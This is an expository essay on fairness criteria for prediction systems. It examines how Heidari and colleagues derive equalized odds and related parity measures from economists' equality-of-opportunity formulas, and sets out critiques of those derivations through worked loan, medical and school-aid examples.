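| Alice | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | 5 | 2nd |

Under the absolute view, Alice and Bob must have the same prospects because both have five years of education. The formula requires nothing for Anna or Ben, since neither has the same education as any applicant of the other sex. Under Roemer's view, Alice must have the same prospects as Ben, and Anna the same as Bob. An employer might then give Bob a worse job than Alice even though they have the same number of years of education.

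The women average four years of education and the men six, and the choice between the two views depends on the reason for this gap. If schools turned women away, the absolute view penalizes them for it, while Roemer's ranking corrects for it. If the women freely chose to leave school early, the ranking removes a difference that they may be accountable for. Roemer rules out this possibility by assuming that, without the influence of circumstances, the propensity to make an effort would be distributed the same way in every group. Not everyone accepts this assumption, and the philosopher Brian Barry has defended the absolute view.

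Years of education are also a doubtful measure of effort under the absolute view, which assumes that circumstance does not affect effort. Rawls wants the school system to give equally talented and willing children the same chance of an education, so he would not treat unequal schooling as a fair starting point for comparing adults.

Another drawback of a rank is that it depends on who else is in the group. If a woman with nine years of education also applied for the job, Alice would fall from first of two to second of three, although nothing about her had changed.

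### What follows from ranking

If effort is a person's rank within their group, it has the same distribution in every group, since every group has a top tenth and a bottom tenth. Lefranc and colleagues prove that equality of opportunity then implies that outcomes have the same overall distribution in every group. A group's overall distribution is the average of its distributions at each level of effort. Equality of opportunity makes those distributions the same for all groups, and measuring effort by rank makes their weights in the average the same. When the outcome is a yes-or-no decision, this means equal acceptance rates, or demographic parity.

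The reverse does not hold if luck plays a part. Suppose effort is either low or high and luck takes two equally likely values.

| | Outcomes with low effort | Outcomes with high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 or 2 | 3 or 4 |
| Group 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 or 4 |

In both groups, a quarter of people end up with each of the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4. Opportunities are still unequal, because low effort leads to better outcomes in group 2 than in group 1, while high effort leads to better outcomes in group 1.

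Roemer's own model leaves out luck because, as Andreoli and Lefranc (2013) explain, circumstance and effort together completely determine the outcome. If more effort also always brings a better outcome, then among people with the same circumstances, the person with the tenth-best outcome must have made the tenth-greatest effort. Equality of opportunity then holds exactly when all such groups have the same distribution of outcomes, so economists can test it with data on outcomes and backgrounds, without measuring effort. But this approach counts luck as effort, so a person who wins the lottery appears to have tried hard. Roemer and his co-authors call this unfortunate.

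Lefranc and colleagues kept luck in their model, which they applied to French household surveys from 1979 to 2000 with the father's occupation as the circumstance. They found that inequality of opportunity for income tended to fall over the period, and that the riskiness of incomes was very similar across social origins.

They also doubt that Roemer's ranking is compatible with a broad definition of effort. Roemer ranks people within groups because nobody is responsible for the group they were born into. But nobody is responsible for inherited talent either. The formula expresses Rawls's principle only if effort includes talent, and it is far from obvious that Roemer's argument still applies in that case.

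## Heidari et al.'s construction and its proof

The economists' formula compares the outcomes a policy gives to people who made the same effort in different circumstances. Heidari and colleagues apply it to prediction by finding a counterpart for each of its terms.

| In the economists' formula | In prediction | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Classifier | The lender's rule |
| Circumstance | Irrelevant features | Group 1 or group 2 |
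| Effort | Effort-based utility, D | What an applicant ought to get |
| Outcome | Advantage, U | What an applicant gets, minus what he or she ought to get |

Irrelevant features are those for which a person should not be held accountable, such as race, sex and perhaps less obvious ones like postcode. Accountability features are those that may justify giving one person more than another, such as job-related education and experience. Heidari and colleagues assume that experts and the people affected have already decided which features belong in which group, and mention Roemer's proposal that societies decide this democratically.

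If several features are irrelevant, the formula covers every combination of them. Equal prospects for all combinations of race and sex guarantee equal prospects by race alone and by sex alone, but the reverse does not hold, as the example of the 400 job applicants showed.

### Benefit, desert and advantage

Heidari and colleagues explain their terms with an employer who sets salaries by prediction. The system uses past records to predict the salary that would improve an employee's performance. The benefit received, A, is what the employee gains from the salary the employer actually pays. The effort-based utility, D, is what the employee ought to gain, given only his or her education and experience. Both run from 0 to 1, and the advantage is the difference between them:

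U = A − D.

Suppose a woman and a man both have education and experience that merit a salary of 0.6. If the employer pays her 0.5 and him 0.7, her advantage is −0.1 and his is +0.1. A and D can differ even when the system predicts well, because the salary that best improves an employee's performance may not be the salary the employee merits.

Nobody can observe D directly, so it has to be estimated from a person's features and true label and, in some versions, the classifier's output. The Rawlsian version allows only accountability features and the true label, because the economists' formula assumes that neither circumstance nor policy affects effort.

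Heidari and colleagues argue that U is the right thing to equalize because every real system makes errors. The employer may have chosen a poor target, may misuse the prediction, or may have a system that does badly on new people. Some errors benefit the person concerned and others do harm, and U measures how much. People who do not differ in anything they are accountable for should have the same prospect of gaining or losing in this way. A classifier therefore satisfies "Rawlsian equality of opportunity" if

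P(U ≤ u | G = g, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | G = g′, D = d)

for every level of advantage u, every level of desert d and any two groups g and g′. If the employer underpays a tenth of the men who merit 0.6 by 0.1 or more, it must also underpay a tenth of the women who merit 0.6 by 0.1 or more. The condition does not forbid underpayment. A system that pays everyone exactly what they merit satisfies it, and so does a system that makes many errors but spreads them evenly.

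### The proof for equalized odds

Proposition 1 is about yes-or-no labels and decisions. Besides U = A − D, it makes two assumptions:

- A = Ŷ. A loan is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, and a refusal is worth 0.
- D = Y. An applicant who would repay ought to get a loan, and one who would default ought not to.

Given these assumptions, Rawlsian equality of opportunity is the same condition as equalized odds. The second assumption is a moral claim that many people would dispute, but the proof takes it as given. It has four lines, each of which must hold for any two groups:

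1. P(U ≤ u | G = g, D = d) = P(U ≤ u | G = g′, D = d)
2. P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | G = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ − Y ≤ u | G = g′, Y = y)
3. P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | G = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ ≤ u + y | G = g′, Y = y)
4. P(Ŷ = ŷ | G = g, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | G = g′, Y = y)

Line 1 is the definition. Line 2 follows from the assumptions by substituting Ŷ − Y for U and Y for D. Since Ŷ and Y are each 0 or 1, U can only be −1, 0 or 1. Line 3 follows by adding y to both sides of the inequality, since everyone in the comparison has the same label y.

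Listing the cases is the easiest way to see the step to line 4. Since u has three values and y has two, line 3 compares six probabilities across the groups.

| | u = −1 | u = 0 | u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would default (y = 0) | 0 | Share refused | 1 |
| Would repay (y = 1) | Share refused | 1 | 1 |

Four of the six values are 0 or 1 whatever the lender does. The other two are the refusal rates among would-be defaulters and would-be repayers. Line 3 therefore holds exactly when both refusal rates are equal across groups. The acceptance rates are then equal too, which is line 4, the definition of equalized odds. Every step works in reverse, so the two conditions are equivalent.

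In the loan example, a wrongly refused applicant has U = −1, a wrongly accepted one has U = +1, and everyone else has U = 0.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, U = 0 | 80 of 100 | 32 of 40 |
| Would repay, U = −1 | 20 of 100 | 8 of 40 |
| Would default, U = +1 | 20 of 100 | 32 of 160 |
| Would default, U = 0 | 80 of 100 | 128 of 160 |
| Average U of all applicants | 0 | +0.12 |

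Among people with the same label, the distribution of U is the same in both groups. The group averages still differ, because a group's average advantage is its acceptance rate minus its base rate, which is 50% − 50% = 0 in group 1 and 32% − 20% = 12 percentage points in group 2. Group 2 has the higher average even though a smaller share of its members get loans, because a larger share would default and an error can only benefit a would-be defaulter. The condition permits this difference because it only compares people with the same label.

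### What does the work

The subtraction in U = A − D plays no part in the result. Among people with D = d, the advantage is A − d, so

P(U ≤ u | G = g, D = d) = P(A ≤ u + d | G = g, D = d).

Subtracting d shifts the distribution of A by the same amount in every group, so the distributions of U match exactly when the distributions of A match, whatever A and D stand for. *Interpreting Parity Measures*, a set of lecture notes based on the paper, reverses the sign and uses U = Y − Ŷ for equalized odds. This does not change the criterion.

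Two of the paper's original authors, Michele Loi and Hoda Heidari, later published a proof without the subtraction. In that version, by Loi and colleagues, the benefit A is the decision Ŷ, and the "justifier" J, meaning whatever justifies unequal benefits, is the true label Y. The requirement that people with the same justifier have the same prospects then becomes separation. A justifier can be something other than accountability, such as need.

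The benefit can also differ from the decision. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, assign a payoff to each combination of decision and true label. Suppose a loan is worth 5 to someone who repays it and −3 to someone who defaults and ruins their credit record, while a refusal is worth 0. In the loan example, would-be repayers in each group then gain 4 on average (80% of 5), and would-be defaulters lose 0.6 (20% of 3). Baumann and colleagues prove that equal average benefits across groups among people with the same label amount to equalized odds, provided that the payoffs are the same in every group and that, for each label, a loan and a refusal have different payoffs.

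The equivalence fails if the payoffs differ between groups. Suppose a loan is worth 5 to a repayer in group 1 and 8 to a repayer in group 2, perhaps because group 2 has fewer other ways to borrow. Equal true positive rates of 80% would give repayers an average benefit of 4 in group 1 and 6.4 in group 2. To equalize the benefits at 4, the lender would have to accept only 50% of the repayers in group 2. Few people would call that fair to group 2, which suggests that equal benefit is not always the right aim.

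Equalized odds thus follows from comparing people with the same true label and assuming that a decision is worth the same in every group. Someone who accepts both steps needs no theory of advantage to derive equalized odds.

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, argue that equality of opportunity is a poor rule for distributing prediction errors. A true label may entitle a person to a resource, but they see no reason why it should entitle anyone to fewer errors. Equalized odds does allow this, since a lender may misjudge 20% of repayers and 40% of defaulters in both groups. The objection applies to Heidari and colleagues' own account, in which a classifier distributes errors. But because the subtraction makes no difference, one can also describe the same condition as giving equally entitled people the same chance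 of a loan. The label then entitles people to loans rather than to accuracy, which helps to answer the objection.

### Other assumptions, other criteria

Heidari and colleagues derive three more criteria by changing A and D.

| Criterion | D | A | People compared | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | Y | Ŷ | Those with the same true label | Met: 80% and 80%, 20% and 20% |
| Demographic parity | Constant | Ŷ | Everyone | Not met: 50% and 32% accepted |
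| Equal accuracy | Constant | (Ŷ − Y)² | Everyone | Met: 20% and 20% wrong |
| Predictive value parity | Ŷ | Y | Those with the same decision | Not met: 80% and 50% of accepted applicants repay |

If everyone ought to receive the same benefit, D is a constant and the formula compares whole groups. With A = Ŷ, it requires equal acceptance rates. The constant can have any value, again because subtracting it does not affect the comparison. *Interpreting Parity Measures* suggests that this assumption may suit goods that everyone deserves equally, such as an inalienable right.

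Equal accuracy also has a constant D, but its benefit is the squared error, which is 1 when the decision is wrong and 0 when it is right. A person would therefore gain from any mistake. Heidari and colleagues regard this as the basic ethical problem with equal accuracy, since it treats an employee who earns more than they deserve the same as one who earns less. Kuppler and colleagues agree that equalized odds fits equality of opportunity but argue that equal accuracy does not, because it ignores the true label and so cannot reflect merit.

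For predictive value parity, the benefit is the true outcome, and the classifier's decision determines what a person deserves, D. The Rawlsian version does not allow D to depend on the classifier, so Heidari and colleagues class the criterion as luck egalitarian instead. They concede that using a prediction to measure desert may sound odd, but defend it by comparison with drunk driving. The law punishes drunk drivers for the risk they take, whether or not they crash, because crashing is largely a matter of luck.

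That example supports holding people accountable for risk, but a prediction is only an estimate of risk. If a lender replaced its classifier, some applicants would get a different Ŷ, and therefore a different D, without doing anything differently. The drunk driver's risk depends on the drinking and the driving, and changing the court's software would not affect it.

A second example, an online course, is meant to satisfy both assumptions. Students can take a difficult oral exam in any month, but those who fail must wait a year to try again. The learning platform uses data on how each student has studied to predict whether the student would pass. Passing is the benefit, so A = Y. Heidari and colleagues think it plausible that students are responsible for their predicted chances, which reflect how they studied, so D = Ŷ. A fair system's "pass" predictions would then come true equally often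 for students of each race, and the same would hold for its "fail" predictions.

Loi and colleagues also found it hard to illustrate this criterion. They imagine a company that lets amateurs drive a racing car but advises the riskier ones against it. On the moral view they assume, drivers whom the company advised to race deserve to survive, and drivers who ignored its warning deserve it less. They admit choosing this view to fit the criterion, though they expect that better cases exist.

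### The clinical example

Heidari and colleagues give a medical example of a practical use of demographic parity. Doctors must decide which patients should undergo an invasive examination. The decision is worth 1 to a patient if it is correct, meaning that patients with the disease are examined and healthy ones are not, and −1 if it is wrong. Every patient deserves the best result, so D = 1 for everyone.

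The two assumptions behind demographic parity are that D is constant and that A = Ŷ. The second fails here because the examination harms healthy people, whereas A = Ŷ would make it good for anyone who gets it. The benefit is instead 1 when the doctors decide correctly and −1 when they do not, so U is 0 for a correct decision and −2 for a wrong one. Equality of opportunity then requires the same share of wrong decisions in each group, which is equal accuracy.

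We can check this with the numbers from the loan example. Suppose that 100 of the 200 patients in group 1 and 40 of the 200 in group 2 are sick, and that doctors examine 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy in each group. They examine 50% of group 1 and 32% of group 2, which violates demographic parity. But in each group 160 patients have U = 0 and 40 have U = −2, so the classifier satisfies the definition. If the doctors instead examined 100 patients from each group, starting with the sick, they would achieve demographic parity, but 60 healthy patients in group 2 would be examined needlessly and have U = −2, while everyone in group 1 would have U = 0.

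Heidari and colleagues conclude from the case that sick patients of every race should have the same chance of being examined, and healthy patients the same chance of avoiding an examination. This third criterion is equalized odds. It follows from the payoffs if one compares the sick with the sick and the healthy with the healthy, but a constant D puts all patients in a single class.

Baumann and colleagues give a medical example in which assuming that a decision benefits everyone equally causes harm. A new drug cures cancer but gives some patients severe side effects. Measured in healthy life lost over a year, a patient cured without side effects loses nothing, an untreated patient loses 0.4, and a treated patient with side effects loses 0.8. Treatment therefore helps on average only if the chance of avoiding side effects is above 50%. Suppose side effects are more common in a minority group.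 To treat the same share of both groups, a hospital would have to treat some minority patients whose chance of avoiding them is below 50%, say 30%. Those patients would lose 0.56 on average, compared with 0.4 without treatment. Demographic parity would make them worse off, even if one agrees that all patients have an equal claim to be free of cancer.

### Two ranks or a hundred

The proof for predictive value parity has a different weakness. Roemer's version of the formula compares people at the same rank in their own group's distribution of effort. Heidari and colleagues rank people by D, which here equals Ŷ, and reason that because Ŷ has only two values, there are only two ranks, accepted and refused. People of the same rank are then people who received the same decision, and predictive value parity follows.

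A rank in Roemer's sense, however, is a position within a group, such as being ahead of 60% of its members. In the loan example, accepted applicants fill the top 50% of group 1 but only the top 32% of group 2. An applicant ahead of 60% of group 1 therefore gets a loan, while an applicant ahead of 60% of group 2 is refused. If "accepted" counts as a single rank, these two applicants have different ranks even though they hold the same position in their groups.

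One can still call each value of D a rank. The luck egalitarian formula then becomes identical to the Rawlsian one, because people have the same rank exactly when they have the same D. Under this convention equalized odds is luck egalitarian too, since "would repay" is one rank and "would default" is the other, and the proof of Proposition 1 applies unchanged. The only remaining difference between the two conceptions is that the luck egalitarian one lets D depend on the classifier. Roemer used ranks to correct for groups having different distributions of effort, but this convention makes no such correction.

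Lefranc and colleagues' result about ranked effort implies that, with true percentile ranks, giving applicants at the same rank the same chance of a loan would make the overall acceptance rates equal. The lender's rates of 50% and 32% would not meet this requirement. Using true ranks is also closer to how other writers apply the idea. Arif Khan and colleagues describe a college that ranks applicants among others with the same circumstances and admits the top candidates from each group, and *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) describes a similar method. A lender with 164 loans for two groups of 200 would give 82 to the top applicants in each group.

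Predictive value parity is not enough if one compares advantage at each true rank instead of at each decision. The online course can serve as an example, with the same numbers as the teacher's marking of Buddhist and Muslim students' papers. The platform predicts that 3 of the 303 students in one group and 300 of the 303 in the other will pass. Predictive value parity holds exactly, as it did for the grades. But 100 students in the first group and 1 in the second pass despite being predicted to fail (U = +1), while 1 student in the first group and 100 in the second fail despite being predicted to pass (U = −1). Equal advantage at each true rank would require the overall distributions of U to be the same, and these are nearly opposite.

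The two ways of ranking agree if the classifier accepts the same share of each group. In that case, predictive value parity also requires the groups to have equal base rates, which real groups often lack. Proposition 4 is therefore correct for ranks as its proof defines them, but it does not connect predictive value parity with the ranking that Roemer proposed.

### The impossibility result as a moral disagreement

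Heidari and colleagues interpret the conflict between equalized odds and predictive value parity in moral terms. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same true label are equally accountable, and predictive value parity assumes the same of people with the same prediction. They argue that at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in most settings, so there is usually no moral need to satisfy both criteria.

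Loi and colleagues similarly hold that fairness requires each criterion only where the right benefit and justifier fit it, and that often neither criterion will fit. Arif Khan and colleagues also interpret the result as a conflict of values, but for them the conflict is between formal equality of opportunity and substantive views, which are about the chance to develop qualifications. They write that philosophers expect values to compete, so the result should surprise no one. They also object to Heidari and colleagues' method, because they think mathematical proofs hide the moral views that people must be able to state when choosing between criteria.

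This interpretation helps a decision maker who has already decided what people are accountable for. It is a less reliable explanation of why people disagree. The propositions show that certain moral assumptions lead to a criterion, but someone can favour the criterion for other reasons. In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe defended its score by pointing to its similar predictive values across races. Under Heidari and colleagues' mapping, Northpointe would be assuming that defendants deserve their scores, and that the benefit at stake is avoiding arrest rather than being released. But Northpointe could instead hold that a score should mean the same thing to a judge whatever the defendant's race, which involves no claim about desert. Similarly, Hardt and colleagues recommend equalized odds mainly as a way to find problems, which does not commit them to D = Y.

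### The crime-data illustration

Heidari and colleagues also propose a fairness measure for graded predictions. Roemer's formula is too demanding there, because people have infinitely many ranks and usually no model is best at all of them. Following one of Roemer's compromises, they average utility over all ranks and choose the model that maximizes this average for the worst-off group, within a limit on prediction error. This average is the group's average utility, so the measure no longer depends on ranks.

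Subtracting D made no difference in the proofs, but it can now change which group counts as worst off. In the loan example, group 2 is worse off by average benefit A (0.32, against 0.50 for group 1), but group 1 is worse off by average advantage U (0, against +0.12 for group 2).

To illustrate the measure, Heidari and colleagues used data on 1,994 American communities to predict rates of violent crime. They scaled the outcome so that y runs from 0 to 1 and higher values mean less crime, and compared communities whose residents are mostly white with those where most are Black, Hispanic or Asian. They invented a utility function for each group:

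- Mostly white: U = (1 + 0.5ŷy) − 0.5ŷ
- Mostly non-white: U = (1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ) − y

Heidari et al. compared their method with an earlier one that narrows the gap between groups in how far predictions are too high or too low. The earlier method closed these gaps quickly but did very poorly on the average utility of the worst-off group. As they allowed more prediction error, their own method raised that average, but the gaps grew. They conclude that enforcing the wrong fairness measure can have "devastating" effects on a disadvantaged group.

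The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. Heidari et al.'s method maximizes the same quantity they use to compare the two methods, so it was bound to do well. The utility formulas would also normally make the mostly white communities the "disadvantaged" group in the results. If a community has y = 0.8 and the prediction is exactly right, its utility is 0.92 if it is mostly white and 3.72 if it is not. As long as predictions are between 0.2 and 1, a mostly white community never scores above 1 and a mostly non-white one never scores below 1. A higher prediction of safety also never raises a mostly white community's utility, because its D rises with the prediction at least as fast as its benefit does. The earlier method pushes predictions upwards, which is enough to explain its poor result. Heidari et al. say that they made up the utilities for illustration and that the functions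 reflect no deep knowledge of how crime and policing affect residents.

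## Can the true outcome stand for what people are accountable for?

The proof that equalized odds is Rawlsian equality of opportunity needs two assumptions that cannot be checked mathematically. D = Y treats the true label as the measure of what a person ought to get, and A = Ŷ treats the decision itself as the benefit. Both are harder to defend for real labels and decisions than in the loan example, where they seem harmless and 400 invented applicants either repay or default.

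### Labels that record the wrong thing

A label can misstate what a person did or needs. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, describes a study of an algorithm that estimated patients' health risks by predicting the cost of their care. Costs depend on income and insurance as well as illness, so Black patients got lower risk scores than white patients who were equally ill. Crime prediction has a similar weakness, because police records reflect both what the police do and what offenders do.

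*Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) mentions a lending case in which clerks are more lenient with men who pay late than with women who do. Suppose 200 men and 200 women have borrowed before, and the clerks overlook half of the men's late payments.

| Past conduct and record | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Paid on time | 100 | 100 |
| Paid late, recorded as on time | 50 | 0 |
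| Paid late, recorded as late | 50 | 100 |

A lender that predicts these records perfectly satisfies equalized odds, with a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% for both sexes. Yet it lends to half of the men who paid late and to none of the women who did. Suppose instead that the lender accepts 80% of customers who actually paid on time and 20% of those who paid late, whatever their sex. Measured against the records, its true positive rate is 90 in 150, or 60%, for men and 80% for women. An auditor who trusted the records would conclude that the lender favours women.

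Weerts and colleagues conclude that when records are biased in this way, measures of predictive performance cannot be a condition of fairness. In principle, a better label would answer this objection. The objection applies to predictive value parity as well as equalized odds, because both depend on the same records.

### Accurate labels with an unfair history

An accurate label may itself result from injustice, a deeper problem that better records would not resolve. Heidari and colleagues themselves write that true labels are at best "only a reflection of the current state of affairs", which past injustice may have shaped. They accept equalized odds as a measure of equal opportunity only after someone has examined whether people with the same label deserve the same in the case at hand.

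Kasy imagines a company whose algorithm promotes the employees who will add most to its profits. The algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal. Past data suggest that Lakisha is more likely than her colleagues to have children and that Jamal is more likely to have to care for elderly relatives, so both might be less available outside regular hours. If the algorithm always predicts correctly who will add most, it satisfies equalized odds, as any perfect predictor does. But calling this equality of opportunity requires holding Jamal accountable for his relatives' old age.

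The safeguard against such cases in Heidari and colleagues' definition does not work here. The Rawlsian version keeps race out of D as a feature but allows the true label in, whatever produced that label, so if race affected the label, it also affects D.

### Luck

Labels also depend on luck. Heidari and colleagues use the example of drunk driving to defend predictive value parity, but it counts against D = Y. If the label were "caused a crash", then under D = Y a drunk driver who got home safely would count as more deserving than an equally drunk one who caused a crash.

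Luck can change whether a decision rule is judged fair, even when it favours no group. Suppose that applicants are accountable only for being careful with money, and that in both groups 90% of careful people and 30% of careless people repay. In group 1, 80 of every 100 applicants are careful, compared with 40 of every 100 in group 2. A lender who could see who was careful and lent only to them would treat equally careful people alike.

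| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, repay (get a loan) | 72 | 36 |
| Careless, would repay (refused) | 6 | 18 |
| True positive rate | 92% | 67% |
| Careful, default (get a loan) | 8 | 4 |
| Careless, would default (refused) | 14 | 42 |
| False positive rate | 36% | 9% |

The lender violates equalized odds by a wide margin. Among people who would repay, a third in group 2 are careless but lucky, compared with one in 13 in group 1, so people with the same label are not equally careful. If the two groups had the same share of careful people, the lender would satisfy equalized odds.

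### Whose goal the label serves

The label is whatever the decision maker wants to predict. Kasy and Abebe (2020) object in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that fairness criteria of this kind define merit by the decision maker's goal. An employer who could predict productivity perfectly, and hired everyone whose productivity justified the wage, would have equal true positive rates across groups. Inequality that increases the employer's profits would then count as fair, whatever caused the differences in productivity.

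In one of their examples, an employer gets a subsidy for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. They measure fairness by predictive values, but equalized odds leads to the same conclusion. Suppose there are 100 applicants of each of four kinds. Without the job, members of the advantaged group have an income of 1 and members of the disadvantaged group have 0. The job adds 1.

| Applicants | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
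|---|---|---|
| Advantaged, productive | 2 (hired) | 2 (hired) |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 (not hired) | 1 (not hired) |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 (hired) | 1 (hired) |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 (hired) | 0 (not hired) |

With the subsidy, the false positive rate is 100% in the disadvantaged group and 0% in the advantaged one. Ending the subsidy satisfies equalized odds, but its only effect on incomes is to leave 100 disadvantaged people with nothing. The comparison is not quite even, because the subsidy also pays for 100 extra jobs. But equalized odds does not account for inequalities outside the system, so it can rule out a policy that reduces them.

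In his later review, Kasy explicitly applies the objection to equalized odds and argues that the conflict between fairness and profit disappears when profits are at their maximum. He proves that the gap in error rates must be small if profits are close to those of a decision maker who knows every true label. This is a demanding condition. In the loan example, if both kinds of error cost the same, his result limits the gap in true positive rates to 14 times the overall error rate. With errors in 1% of decisions, the gap could be at most 14 points. But the most profitable lending rule in that example makes errors in 19% of decisions, so the limit is far above 100 points and doesn't restrict the gap at all. The actual gap is 20 points, since the rule accepts 70% of the applicants who would repay in group 1 and 50% in group 2.

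Kasy and Abebe are right that the lender's goal determines who counts as equal. But equalized odds restricts how the lender may treat those people, and the lender in Hardt and colleagues' paper gave up a fifth of its maximum profit to comply. Kasy and Abebe's objection is also weaker when the decision maker's goal matches the interests of the people judged, as when a doctor looks for patients who need treatment.

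### Unequal base rates

Equalized odds implies demographic parity when base rates are equal, so it permits a gap in loan acceptance rates, which demographic parity forbids, only when base rates differ. It permits the gap on the ground that the labels justify it.

This creates a difficulty for D = Y. On the absolute view of effort, circumstance must not have affected what people are accountable for. If D = Y and the circumstance is race, race must not have affected repayment. But the permission to accept groups at different rates matters only where repayment differs by race. The difficulty can be stated as an argument:

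1. D = Y is legitimate only if group membership has not affected the label.
2. Anything that group membership has not affected is equally common in every group.
3. So wherever D = Y is legitimate, base rates are equal, and equalized odds requires equal acceptance rates.

Someone who accepts both premises can never use equalized odds to justify unequal acceptance rates. The second premise is close to Roemer's assumption that, without the influence of circumstances, every group would make the same effort. It is also the weaker premise, because a correlation between group and label does not show that one caused the other. If a bank advertises in the richest districts of one group and the poorest districts of another, its applicants from the two groups will have different base rates even if the groups as a whole are identical. Base rates may also differ because one group is younger and young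 borrowers default more often.

Equal base rates also do not show that circumstance had no effect, because circumstance can make repayment harder without changing how often people repay. For example, women who earn less than men might repay just as often by giving up things that men can afford.

A gap in base rates therefore does not refute D = Y, but the gap must be explained by something people are accountable for. Neither the bank's advertising nor a borrower's age qualifies. D = Y would be easier to defend if members of a group shared a choice, such as a religious community that avoids debt. For race, such explanations are harder to find. Kasy notes that researchers usually cannot vary a person's race in an experiment, so it is unclear what an effect of race would be, and adds that one might say race causes nothing "but racism does". On that view, the question is whether racism has affected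 the label, and few people would confidently deny that it has affected American credit records.

This difficulty arises only if the label measures accountability. Weerts and colleagues describe a deadly disease and a preventive treatment with severe side effects. The disease is more common in group A because its members often live where affordable, nutritious food is hard to find. Suppose 100 of 200 people in group A and 40 of 200 in group B would get the disease without treatment, and a hospital can treat 140 people. If it treated 70 from each group, at least 30 people in group A who need the treatment would go without it, and at least 30 in group B would risk the side effects for no benefit. The hospital should compare people by their labels, even though injustice caused the difference between the groups, because the treatment helps only those who would otherwise get the disease.

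### When the decision is not the benefit

A = Ŷ gives a loan the same value for everyone who gets one. Weerts and colleagues assume, more realistically, that a loan helps people who can repay it on time and harms those who will default. Baumann and colleagues proved that equalized odds still follows, as long as payoffs do not vary by group and nobody is indifferent between a loan and a refusal. Under A = Ŷ, group 2 in the loan example had the higher average advantage because it had more would-be defaulters who got loans. If a loan is instead worth 5 to a repayer and −3 to a defaulter, group 1 has the higher average benefit, 1.7 compared with 0.32. Equal false positive rates now mean that would-be defaulters in each group have the same chance of being harmed. A lender with a lower false positive rate in one group could comply by lending to more of that group's would-be defaulters, which would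 hurt them without helping anyone.

Baumann and Heitz (2022), in *Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making*, consider would-be defaulters who are equally well off with or without a loan. Fairness then requires only equal true positive rates. The same weaker condition follows if one thinks that would-be defaulters have no claim to a loan, so that unequal chances among them are not unfair. The case for full equalized odds therefore depends on people with Y = 0 having something at stake that the system should distribute fairly.

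A prediction also affects people only when someone acts on it. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, note that a bank's decision depends on its interest rate and business strategy as well as on the predicted chance of repayment, and that a COMPAS score leads to discrimination only when judges act on it. They would therefore judge the fairness of the prediction and the decision rule together. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, is more sceptical, arguing that the statistical properties of algorithms tend to have "at best a nebulous relationship" with what happens to people.

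### Fair equality of chances

Loi and colleagues removed both assumptions from the principle itself. Their "fair equality of chances" requires that people who are equal in the justifier J have the same expected benefit, whatever their socially salient group:

E(A | J = j, G = g) = E(A | J = j, G = g′)

for every value j and any two groups g and g′, where E is the average. To apply it, one must first say what a just distribution would be, and then work out from this what the benefit is and what justifies having more of it. The principle is meant for procedures that aim at a just result but sometimes miss it, such as criminal trials. It is only a necessary condition of fairness. A court that decided every case by lottery would meet it, although many of the verdicts would be unjust.

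If the benefit A is the decision Ŷ and the justifier J is the true label Y, the condition becomes separation, because the average of a 0-or-1 variable is the probability that it is 1. Loi and colleagues write that separation satisfies their principle if and only if A = Ŷ and J = Y. Requiring A = Ŷ is slightly too strict, since payoffs of 5, −3 and 0 lead to the same criterion.

Other justifiers lead to other criteria. Baumann and Heitz add that if observed factors justify unequal benefits, the principle requires equal acceptance rates among people who share those factors. *From fair predictions to just decisions?* (2022) lists equality, desert, need and efficiency as principles that can guide the allocation of scarce goods, whereas Heidari and colleagues' D covers only what people are accountable for. This wider choice of justifiers still leaves the problem of finding a suitable label, and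 Loi and colleagues concede that the real world may never offer one that fits the justifier.

### Cash for pupils at risk

Loi and colleagues' main example of a case where they think separation is right is a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. They assume that a just distribution would give cash to every child who would otherwise leave early, and to no one else. The cash is the benefit, and the fact that a child would otherwise leave is the justifier. Among children who would leave, the chance of getting cash must then be the same for every race. The same applies among children who would stay, who get cash only by mistake.

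Suppose that there are 200 Black and 200 white children, and that the error rates are those of the loan example.

| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Would leave and get cash | 80 of 100 | 32 of 40 |
| Would stay and get cash | 20 of 100 | 32 of 160 |
| Recipients who would otherwise leave | 80 of 100 | 32 of 64 |
| Children without cash who will leave | 20 of 100 | 8 of 136 |

Loi and colleagues admit that the result is somewhat counterintuitive. Among recipients, 50% of the white children would have stayed in school anyway, compared with 20% of the Black children. Among children who get nothing, 20% of the Black children will leave, compared with 6% of the white children. The city therefore seems to have set a higher bar for Black children. Loi and colleagues reply that either separation or sufficiency must fail when base rates differ, and that either failure is somewhat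 counterintuitive. Since the benefit here is cash and the risk of leaving school justifies it, separation is the one to keep.

The case also avoids the difficulty about base rates. A child who would leave school because of poverty needs the money just as much if injustice caused the poverty. A higher base rate is then a good reason to give a group more aid, and we don't have to assume that race had no effect on the label. Equalized odds is therefore better justified as a response to need than as a reward for what people are accountable for. But Heidari and colleagues derived the criterion from accountability, so a defence based on need is a different argument from theirs.

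The label is still hard to obtain, because the justifier is what a child would do without cash, and the city sees only what each child did. Suppose that, among recipients who would otherwise have left school, cash keeps half of the Black children and three quarters of the white children enrolled. The city then records 60 Black children who left, of whom 40 had received cash, and 16 white children who left, of whom 8 had. The recorded true positive rates are 67% for Black children and 50% for white children, although the real rate is 80% for both. Loi and colleagues say that one can normally check their principle only afterwards, when outcomes are known. Here even waiting does not reveal the right outcome, because the cash has changed what some children did.

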